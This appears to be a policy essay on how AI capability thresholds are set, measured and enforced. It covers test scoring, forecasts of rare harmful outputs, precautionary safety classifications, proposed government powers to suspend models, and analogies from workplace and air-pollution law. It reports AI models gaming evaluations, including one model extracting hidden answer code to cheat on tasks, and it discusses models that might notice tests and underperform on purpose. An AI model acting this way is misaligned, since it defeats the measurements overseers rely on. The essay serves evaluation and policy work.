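Testers also have to agree on what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

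| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably.

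The best way to score cheating probably depends on the capability being tested. If the threshold concerns AI research, a model that steals the answer hasn't shown whether it can do the research, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. If the threshold concerns hacking, getting around a test's controls is itself some evidence of the capability.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach "Critical", OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions. METR had made a similar judgement about an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it called a low-risk improvement. It estimated that model's 50% time horizon at 162 minutes, with a range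 from 75 to 350 minutes. METR didn't simply compare the time horizon with a fixed limit in either case.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

A company can run a dangerous task ten times, or perhaps a thousand, but its customers may send a model billions of requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to bridge this gap. They started with what they call a query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model gives a particular kind of harmful answer to that query. If *n* queries have elicitation probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, the chance that at least one of them produces the harmful answer is:

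1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)

This is pass@*k* with a different probability for each try, so the overall risk can be high even if no single query works often.

Much of the risk tends to come from a few unusually effective queries, which a small test will probably miss. Jones and colleagues found that the best queries get better fairly regularly as the sample grows. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in *n* reaches. When they plotted −log(−log *Q*(*n*)) against log *n*, the points for large *n* lay roughly on a straight line. They fitted the line to the ten most effective queries in a small test and extended it to larger *n*.

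Suppose that the best 1 query in 100 works 1 time in 10,000, or 10<sup>−4</sup>, and the best 1 in 1,000 works 1 time in 1,000, or 10<sup>−3</sup>. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, the best 1 query in 10,000 will work about 0.6% of the time and the best 1 in 100,000 about 2% of the time. A developer could make this forecast without having seen any query that works even 1% of the time.

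When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence for each substance because this takes little computation, but real instructions can take many forms. They also assumed that later queries would resemble the test queries and that attackers would not adapt. Their largest deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test, which is still far smaller than a popular chatbot's traffic.

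Later work supports the main worry. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%. Both models had safety training, so a rare harmful answer shows that the model has the information and that its refusals sometimes fail. A helpful-only version might produce the information nearly every time, so the rarity of harmful answers doesn't show that the model has trouble producing it.

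*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method for estimating very small elicitation probabilities directly. Forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues could then use these estimates. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often artificial prompts make a model produce extremely long or repetitive answers. They warn that their probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

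OpenAI has tried a more direct method, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and had the new model write the next reply. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4 it did no better overall than assuming no change, and it underestimated one kind of misbehaviour by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues put the lowest rate they could detect at about 0.003%, or 1 conversation in 33,000.

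### Why a test can miss a capability

A low success rate may reflect the test's restrictions more than the model's ability. For example, when AISI measures time horizons, it limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that this limit and its simple software setup understate what the models can do. Under the limit, GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth on every attempt. On the simulated networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance was still rising at that limit.

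A model can also fail a test because it gets stuck on something unrelated to the capability being tested. In April, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the attempt didn't show how well it could attack the industrial ones. AISI rightly declined to conclude that the model was bad at industrial attacks.

The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to match their effort to what realistic attackers could manage. It also suggests leaving a margin for better techniques or treating results as valid for a limited time, because users often find ways to get more out of a model in the months after its release. Repeated testing of the current model doesn't account for these later gains. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* notes that pass@*k* neither predicts nor sets an upper bound on what a model could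 do after more training. Someone who stole the weights could do that training.

A model's awareness of being tested is harder to deal with. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason a good deal about the test environment. Noticing a test isn't the same as deliberately doing badly in it, but a model that did both could fail a dangerous task a thousand times in a row. Those failures would all have the same cause, so they couldn't be used to calculate the usual upper limit on how often the model could succeed.

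Williams and colleagues found that models showed far less awareness of being tested when the conversations came from real users. Such conversations help with estimating everyday misbehaviour, but are less useful for dangerous capabilities, since ordinary ChatGPT conversations presumably contain very few serious attempts to attack a water utility.

### Success rates in company frameworks

AI companies rarely say how often a model must succeed before it crosses a threshold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the policies of twelve companies as of December 2025. Nine of these policies set capability thresholds. METR quotes the biological-weapons thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, and none of these passages includes a success rate.

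Anthropic's threshold referred to the "ability to significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI's applies when a model "can provide meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. "Can" might mean once in 50 tries or nearly always. Meta comes closest to setting a standard of reliability, with a scenario in which small groups of low- and moderate-skill people "can consistently execute" complex laboratory procedures. But "consistently" could mean in 60% or 95% of attempts, and it describes the people using the model rather than the model.

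OpenAI's threshold comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which in May OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability tests. So after the framework is public, someone at the company still has to decide what test result is high enough to cross the threshold.

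METR reports that xAI and Magic rely more heavily on quantitative benchmarks than most other developers do. This makes a threshold more precise, but a benchmark score is typically the share of questions a model gets right. A 50% cutoff on a hacking benchmark would not specify how often the model must complete a real attack.

Companies have a reasonable excuse for the omission. The Frontier Model Forum says that deciding what level of performance removes a barrier to harm is among the hardest parts of these assessments. Some developers use human experts for comparison. If a novice using the model still performs well below expert level, they treat that as evidence that the barrier remains. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they are flexible while the science is young. Sometimes a company cannot tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in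 *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra.

Still, the flexibility makes the thresholds hard for outsiders to check. The EU's code of practice requires companies to define risk tiers that are "measurable", and a tier based on what a model "can" do doesn't seem to meet that standard unless it specifies a success rate and a number of tries.

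### Whether one success should be enough

One argument for counting any success is that it fits the ordinary meaning of "can". A high jumper who clears two metres in 3 of 10 attempts can jump two metres. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) applies much the same idea to AI agents. It treats pass@*k* at large *k* as a test of whether a model can solve a problem at all, whereas pass@*k* at small *k* mostly reflects how reliably the model solves it.

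A rule that requires reliable success might also trigger protections only after a model has become useful to a patient attacker. Attackers can often retry, and tests tend to understate what a model can do. Developers can also train a model to repeat behaviour that worked, so an ability that shows only sometimes may become reliable quite quickly.

Taken literally, though, the rule covers everything, just as counting any failure would make every AI system defective. A program that types random letters will produce working attack code if it runs enough times, but nobody needs protection from such a program.

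The rule would also penalize careful testing. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task once in 1,000 tries on average. A developer that runs the test ten times has a 1% chance of seeing a success, while one that runs it 1,000 times has a 63% chance. Two companies with identical models could easily end up on opposite sides of the threshold, and the one that tested less would face fewer duties.

Scoring errors can also make a model appear to succeed when it hasn't. If an automatic grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, a model with no ability has a 63% chance of at least one apparent success in 100 runs. Checking each success by hand can fix this, and is practical if successes are rare. But the results for GPT-5.6 Sol show that even people who examine the attempts can struggle to decide which ones count as successes.

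A better rule would count successes within a fixed number of tries, chosen to match the threat. For network attacks, a regulator might say that a model has the capability if it has at least a 50% chance of one success in 20 tries, with safeguards off and a stated budget for each try. A model meets this standard if its success rate per try is at least 3.4%. The invented model meets it even if its true rate is only 7%. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 tries does not meet it, and more tests would only confirm this.

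The number of tries would have to be much larger for threats such as finding flaws in software, where an attacker can make thousands of attempts and check each one automatically. It might be 1 for an attack that would be noticed if it failed. In that case, a 50% cutoff would be too lenient for the worst harms, because a 30% chance of poisoning a city's water is already far too high.

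## Risks that are feared, suspected or not ruled out

Even a precise cutoff, such as a 50% chance of at least one success in 20 tries, doesn't settle what to do about a model that may or may not be above it. Suppose the developer of the invented model builds a successor, which fails to break into the water utility in all 10 attempts with its safeguards off. The cutoff works out to a 3.4% success rate per try, but 10 failures out of 10 fit any rate up to about 26%, so the developer can't yet tell whether the successor is dangerous or harmless.

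People often call such a danger a "perceived risk", but they use the phrase for both fear and reasonable suspicion. The utility's customers may fear the successor without knowing how it did in any test. An engineer at the company may reasonably suspect that it is dangerous, having seen logs in which the model got much further into the control system than the official results suggest. The testers, for their part, have an unresolved result. A law could sensibly respond to all three, but not in the same way.

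### Fear

The US Supreme Court has mostly refused to treat fear of a future event as a harm in itself. Its best-known case on the subject concerned Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant where one of the two reactors partly melted down in 1979. When the owner later wanted to restart the other reactor, a residents' group argued that this would seriously damage the mental health of people living nearby. The group wanted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to study that risk under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies assess the environmental effects of their major decisions.

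In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Court ruled unanimously against the residents. Justice William Rehnquist accepted that psychological damage is damage to health, but held that the Act covers only effects with a "reasonably close causal relationship" to a change in the physical environment. He thought the causal chain was too long in this case, because the residents' illness would come from their perception of a risk, and the accident they feared might never happen. He also worried that agencies would have to spend heavily on psychiatric expertise, and suggested that people who object to a policy should fight it through politics.

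The ruling applies only to the effects of worrying about an accident. Rehnquist distinguished these from the effects of an actual accident, which the Commission had already studied. An AI law could make the same distinction by requiring a developer to assess a possible attack on a water utility but not people's distress at the possibility.

Two later cases concern who can sue. Federal courts hear a lawsuit only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury or faces one soon enough. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They feared the government would intercept their own calls with clients and sources, and some had started flying abroad to talk in person.

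The Court rejected the case 5–4 because the threatened injury was not "certainly impending". For the injury to occur, the government would have had to target the plaintiffs' contacts, use this law rather than another, get a special court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and capture the plaintiffs' own words among them. Even if each step were 80% likely and independent of the others, the chance of all five would be only about 33%. The majority also held that the plaintiffs could not create an injury by spending money to avoid a hypothetical one. But it acknowledged in a footnote that the Court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of injury instead.

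In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged people as possible terrorists because their names resembled names on a government list. The company had sent misleading reports about 1,853 members of the class action to businesses. Another 6,332 members had the same kind of alert in their files, but the company had not sent their reports to businesses during the period in question. The Court, again 5–4, allowed only the first group to claim damages. It said that a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk can justify an order to prevent the harm, but that the risk alone does not justify compensation. The second group had not shown that they knew about the alerts, so the Court did not decide whether worrying about them would have counted as harm.

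In *Risk and Anxiety* (2018), the law professors Daniel Solove and Danielle Citron argue that victims of a data breach suffer harm before anyone misuses their data. A thief can wait years to use a stolen Social Security number, and in the meantime the victims worry and spend money on protection. Solove and Citron point out that courts already compensate some patients whose doctors negligently reduce their chance of recovery, and some people who reasonably fear a disease after exposure to it. Under their approach, courts would decide whether to compensate a victim by considering how likely and severe the future injury is and whether a reasonable person would be anxious about it.

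Their argument seems strong for people whose own situation has got worse. If an AI agent copies the records of 200,000 patients, each patient faces a new risk because their own records were copied. Someone frightened by reading about a powerful new model may suffer just as much, but their distress is much weaker evidence about the model. Fear also depends on publicity, so a rule that treated it as evidence of danger could restrict a well-known model and miss a more dangerous but obscure one. Other people's fears can also be wrong, which is why disability law has a "regarded as" rule.

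None of these cases stops a legislature from acting on risk. *Clapper* and *TransUnion* limit who can bring a lawsuit in federal court, and *Metropolitan Edison* interprets a single statute. *TransUnion* probably offers the most useful idea for AI, which is that preventing a harm can require less proof than compensating for it.

### Reasonable suspicion

A reasonable suspicion, unlike a fear, rests on facts that someone else can check. California's SB 53 uses this standard to protect whistleblowers. In the text reproduced by AGORA, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law also protects an employee who reasonably believes that the developer has broken its transparency rules. The employee can report to the state's Attorney General,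 a federal authority or a manager, and is protected even if the reasonable belief turns out to be wrong.

If the case reaches court, the employee has to show that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing without the disclosure.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and the standard for using it is lower. An employee only needs to believe "in good faith" that the information indicates a danger or a violation. The engineer with the logs could probably use either route. A colleague with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the internal channel, but might not be protected if they went to the authorities. This seems sensible, since if the suspicion is wrong, an internal inquiry costs less than a government investigation.

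The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill removed contractors, who may include some of the people testing a model. The same amendments made some incidents reportable only if they cause harm. An engineer who immediately reports stolen weights may therefore have legal protection, even though the company does not have to report the theft until it causes harm.

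Public incident databases include cases with even weaker evidence. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated, and it lists alleged developers and alleged victims. Recording allegations helps people notice patterns before courts or investigators reach a conclusion, which may take years. But 50 entries about one chatbot do not establish 50 cases of harm, because several of the claims could later prove false. A law that imposed penalties based on allegations would do damage that is harder to reverse than a mistaken database entry.

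### Precautionary classification

AI companies have had to decide what to do when their own tests are inconclusive. Precautionary classification means treating a model as over a threshold because tests can't rule that out.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. Its policy required them for any model that reached certain capability thresholds. Anthropic explained in its announcement that the requirement also applied if the company had not yet determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" those thresholds. The relevant threshold for Claude Opus 4 concerned helping novices with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

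Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 clearly outperformed the company's previous model on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and did better on tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. These results did not prove that the model could significantly help a novice build a weapon. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company wasn't claiming to know the model was risky, but that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

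Anthropic released the model anyway, with additional safeguards. Separate AI filters blocked a narrow range of answers, at first only about biological weapons, and more than 100 security controls protected the model's weights. The filters needed extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic could return to its ordinary protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.

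*Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* criticizes the decision, noting that the company had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 protections, but its policy did not publicly define that level. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. That may explain the missing definition, but outsiders still had little to check the May 2025 claim against.

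OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for users, OpenAI treated the product as having "High" biological and chemical capability, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It released the product with extra filters and monitoring, and offered rewards to people who found ways around them.

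In February 2026, OpenAI did the same for hacking. It treated a release as "High" in cybersecurity for the first time with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could automate cyberattacks from start to finish. The company added automated monitoring and gave vetted users a separate way to access the more advanced capabilities.

OpenAI was also unsure at first about GPT-6 Astra, in this case whether it reached the higher "Critical" level. Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities and had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI called Astra its first model at the Critical level, and two days later the company began releasing it to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported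 that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

In these four cases, the classification affected how the developer released the model more than whether it did. Astra's classification interrupted some internal work, but even a confirmed Critical rating did not prevent release two days later. The developer made the final judgement each time and had a commercial interest in the result.

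Astra went from "cannot rule out" to "Critical" in 25 days, which shows that an early warning can turn out to be right, but one case doesn't show how often this happens. It would help if companies published what test results would confirm or remove each precautionary classification. Otherwise readers may easily think a capability has been found when it only hasn't been ruled out.

Anthropic has since found that its thresholds were less clear than it expected. When it explained the third version of its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which a model has approached a threshold but tests don't show whether the model has crossed it. Its models now pass most of the quick biology tests. Anthropic responded with precautionary safeguards, but admitted that its uncertainty made a "weak external case" for action by the whole industry. A developer can spend its own money on safeguards because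 of a doubt, but competitors and governments will usually want stronger evidence before they act.

### When the government can suspend a model

The US government has already restricted AI models on something like suspicion. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which barred access from abroad and by foreigners in the United States. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to S&P Global. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* dates the shutdown from 12 June to 1 July.

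It is hard to judge whether the evidence justified the order. Duncan (2026) reported that the government had still not officially explained it nearly a week later, when lawmakers from both parties asked for an explanation. An official later told Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks. When lawmakers asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of another part of the department.

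Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the use of export law unprecedented. *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* objected that because every AI model has vulnerabilities, developers could not predict when the government would act again. A jailbreak shows that a safeguard can fail, but not what an attacker could achieve afterwards.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives text, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Since a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, the definition seems to require that the risk be imminent, but not the disaster. A model that could help with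 an attack two years from now might therefore meet the definition today.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a "preliminary determination", without a completed technical assessment. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would last at most 45 days, more than twice as long as the June shutdown. The developer could request a hearing, at which the government would have to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. No court could review the order during that time, except on constitutional claims.

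A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. A federal court could overturn the order on limited grounds, such as that it was arbitrary. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

The bill doesn't define "adequate evidence". Federal contracting rules use the same phrase for temporarily suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts adopted that meaning, a well-founded suspicion would be enough for a provisional order, but public fear would not. An inconclusive test might be enough if other evidence suggested a material chance of disaster. A lack of proof that the model is safe should not be enough, because the Secretary has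 to determine that the model *presents* a risk.

Anthropic has proposed a narrower power in a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act. Politico obtained the draft and published a report on 16 October 2026, which other outlets have summarised. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the draft as early and private.

| | FRONTIER bill | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
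| Size of the possible harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Source of the harm | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes; evasion of control | Biological weapons, cyberattacks or evasion of control |
| Who can halt a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
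| Other federal agencies | Cannot act on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, except through this procedure | Cannot suspend a model |

Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* says that under the draft bill, the department could not halt a model by itself even after finding an imminent risk. Independent evaluators would have to report such a risk within 72 hours. But CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* says the 72 hours would start when they completed their assessment, so an evaluator who suspected a risk partway through might not have to report it until the assessment was finished.

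### The dispute over 50 people or $1 billion

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that, under the bill, the government could not act against a model that might kill only a few people, or one used for fraud. Anthropic replied that the draft reflected the policy framework it had published in June. According to CNA, the company also said that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" and would require testing, transparency and independent evaluation. Those duties would apply to covered developers even if their models were far below the threshold for suspension.

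Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER bill. Both bills use the same figures for deaths and damage, but the FRONTIER bill covers more kinds of danger and lets the government act before it goes to court. Anthropic's draft is also narrower in one respect than the company's own June framework. Quartz (2026) listed AI that speeds up AI development as one of the framework's four categories of risk, but it is not among the three reported grounds for suspension in the draft.

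Some of the criticism confuses possible harm with actual harm. Baker Botts notes that no recently disclosed incident has caused anything like $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A court might still have been able to act, because the limit applies to what a model might do. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, the government could have argued that a second escape might do much more damage. But it would have had to show that such an escape was imminent, which would have been difficult once OpenAI had contained the agents.

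The limit produces odd results. A 1% chance of killing 10,000 people could qualify if a court considered 1% a serious enough risk, but a near-certainty of killing 40 people could qualify only if the model also threatened $1 billion in damage. That amount is harder to reach than it may seem. Press accounts say the draft borrows from SB 53, which defines property broadly but separately excludes any loss in the value of equity.

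A high threshold is easier to defend for suspending a model than for reporting an incident, because suspension can cut off millions of users. The weakness of Anthropic's draft, as reported, is that it combines a high threshold with a ban on suspensions by any other agency. If the ban is as broad as it sounds, no federal agency could suspend a model that was about to kill 40 people. The FRONTIER bill avoids this by barring other agencies only from suspensions based on imminent catastrophic risk.

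Requiring a judge's approval could be a useful protection against another unexplained order. It need not be slow, since American judges can grant temporary orders within a day. The draft could be fairly strong if the government had to show only a serious chance of a catastrophe, but the government would almost never succeed if it had to show that one would probably happen. Anthropic had two models shut down in June, so it has an obvious interest in a demanding procedure, but that doesn't weaken the case for judicial review.

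Both texts may change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER bill, which she co-authored, and might advance it without Obernolte.

### Whether to act on a risk that tests have not excluded

The argument for precaution has four premises:

1. There is a real chance that the model is over the threshold.
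2. If it is, releasing it without extra protection could cause severe and irreversible harm.
3. The protection costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.
4. Waiting for clearer evidence would be worse than acting now.

The usual objection to the first premise is that nobody can ever rule anything out. This is literally true, so a rule that applied whenever danger was possible would apply to every model.

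But testers can rule out success rates above a given cutoff with a given level of confidence. If the cutoff is 3.4% per try, 87 independent failures in a row would show with 95% confidence that a model is below it. The successor has failed only 10 times, so its status is unresolved. If it also fails the next 77 attempts, the developer could reasonably treat it as below the cutoff, provided that the test brought out the model's full ability and the model wasn't failing on purpose.

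A rule can also require a positive reason for concern, such as a sharp improvement on related tasks. Anthropic's decision in 2025 suggests that this can work. It launched Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 and found that the smaller model's more modest gains did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds. But the objection gets stronger as models improve. If all the leading models pass the quick tests and nobody can run better ones, a precautionary label will apply to all of them and won't distinguish them.

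Unlike a rule that counts any success, precautionary classification also gives developers a good reason to test, because running fewer tests only prolongs the consequences of an unresolved result.

The second premise is more convincing for some releases than for others. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, although it can't take back what users have already learned from it. It can't recall weights that people have downloaded, so the same doubt justifies more caution before publishing a model's weights.

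Whether the third premise holds depends on the protection. Suppose that a model over the threshold would cause $5 billion of harm on average if released without extra protection. Filters cost $50 million and prevent 90% of that harm, so they are worth buying if there is more than about a 1% chance that the model is over the threshold. Withholding the model costs $2 billion and prevents all the harm, so without filters as an option it would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 40%. With filters available, withholding the model prevents at most another $500 million of harm, so it would not be worth the cost even if the model were certainly over the threshold. Being unable to rule out the danger may therefore be reason enough to use filters but a poor reason to withhold the model, though a much lower chance would justify withholding it if the danger could kill millions.

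The fourth premise is the hardest to assess because precaution has risks of its own. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected to precautionary rules in general because forbidding one risk often increases another. A model that can attack software can also find flaws for defenders to fix, so withholding it might leave more systems open to attack.

Time limits make the fourth premise easier to accept, because a mistaken restriction ends unless someone finds better evidence. The FRONTIER bill would prevent the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order over similar activity without materially different facts. Anthropic said in 2025 that it might remove its extra protections after more testing, but it did not promise an answer by a specific date. A reasonable precaution for the successor model would be to switch on the filters now and set a date for the other 77 attempts.

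## How workplace, environmental and criminal law treat protective measures

Switching on filters would probably make the successor model safer, but lawmakers would still have to decide whether a filtered model counts as less dangerous than an unfiltered one. Disability law ignores the benefits of treatment, except those of ordinary glasses, when determining who has a disability, but takes them into account later. American rules on workplace dust, air pollution, chemical accidents and armed robbery each differ in which protective measures they count. None of these rules mentions AI, so they apply to it only by analogy, but the people who drafted them had to decide which protective measures to trust.

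### Silica dust and respirators

Cutting stone or concrete releases fine particles of crystalline silica, which scar the lungs and can cause cancer. In March 2016, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, published a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air, averaged over eight hours, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2016). OSHA's *Respirable crystalline silica*, the standard for most industries other than construction, defines a worker's exposure as what "would occur if the employee were not using a respirator".

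Suppose the air around a stonecutter contains 400 micrograms of dust per cubic metre. If she wears a respirator that removes 90% of the dust, the air she breathes contains 40, but her exposure for legal purposes is still 400. If her employer instead installs an extraction fan that removes 90% of the dust from the air, she breathes in the same amount, but her exposure for legal purposes falls to 40 and the employer meets the limit.

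OSHA prefers the fan because a respirator protects people only if they use it properly. J. J. Keller (2025), a publisher of compliance guides, notes that each worker needs a respirator that fits, someone has to replace the filters, and people may resist wearing one in hot weather. OSHA's *Exposure Control Priority* calls respirators the "least satisfactory" method of control. Employers must therefore use fans, water sprays and similar measures first, and may rely on respirators only for the dust that those measures can't feasibly remove.

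OSHA is even stricter about exemptions from the silica standard. An employer is exempt only if it has data showing that exposure will stay below 25 micrograms "under any foreseeable conditions". OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Respirable Crystalline Silica* explains that most controls can foreseeably fail, so the data must usually show what exposure would be without them. A workshop whose fan keeps the dust at 20 micrograms still has to follow the standard, because the dust would return if the fan broke. For construction, OSHA's *Silica, Crystalline* grants the exemption only if exposure would stay below 25 micrograms "without implementing any controls".

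Some protective measures do count towards the exemption, such as switching to a material that contains no silica or separating workers from the dust with a permanent wall, because OSHA considers their failure impossible or too unlikely to matter. Employers can also leave the building's ordinary ventilation on during the measurement, since it wasn't installed to control silica.

Instead of measuring its own air, the employer can use industry-wide surveys or calculations based on a material's composition, if they fit its conditions. But a workshop with silica dust and no such data is not exempt. This rule resembles precautionary classification, except that it applies automatically, regardless of the employer's judgement.

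OSHA also disregards respirators when deciding which workers must be offered medical examinations. Employers must offer a free examination, including a chest X-ray, at least every three years to workers whose exposure reaches 25 micrograms on at least 30 days a year. The stonecutter qualifies even if her respirator works perfectly, and if it has been leaking, the X-ray may reveal the damage. Similarly, under the noise standard in the eCFR, employers must run a hearing conservation programme when noise averages 85 decibels over eight hours, "without regard to any attenuation" from earplugs or other protective equipment.

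OSHA estimated the silica rule's total cost at about $1 billion a year, though that covers much more than the preference for fans over respirators. *OSHA issues final silica rule*, in the trade magazine ISHN, reports that industry groups expected substantially higher costs and accused OSHA of ignoring big improvements in respirators. They submitted evidence that respirators would protect people better during tasks such as cutting and grinding. If they were right, some employers have to spend more on protection that works less well. The definition of exposure doesn't reflect this because it disregards the protection from any respirator, however good.

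The eight-hour average is less useful for AI. A worker exposed to silica for just 15 minutes a day reaches the 25-microgram level only if the air contains at least 800 micrograms per cubic meter during that time. Averaging makes sense for lung damage, which usually builds up over years, but not for an attack that could poison a city within hours.

### Air pollution and the power to enforce

Under the Clean Air Act, a factory has heavier duties if it is a "major source". It can qualify by emitting, or having the potential to emit, 10 tons a year of a single hazardous air pollutant. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculates a factory's "potential to emit" from the most it could release under its physical and operational design.

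EPA first calculated this as if the plant had no pollution controls. In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), the D.C. Circuit ruled that the agency must count control equipment built into the plant. EPA then credited controls only if they were "federally enforceable", meaning the federal government could take the owner to court for not using them. Without this condition, an owner could install a filter, avoid the duties of a major source and then switch the filter off to save money.

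Suppose a plant releases 20 pounds of a hazardous solvent per hour without a filter. If it ran for all 8,760 hours of the year, it would release 87.6 tons. With a filter that catches 90% of the solvent, the total would be about 8.8 tons, just under the limit. The plant's legal status then depends on who can make the owner use the filter:

| Who can enforce use of the filter | Only federal enforcement counts | State enforcement also counts |
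| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 87.6 tons: major | 87.6 tons: major |
| The state only | 87.6 tons: major | 8.8 tons: not major |
| The federal government | 8.8 tons: not major | 8.8 tons: not major |

If the plant actually runs the filter and operates for 2,000 hours a year, it releases 2 tons in all six cases. It still counts as a major source in two of the three federal-only cases.

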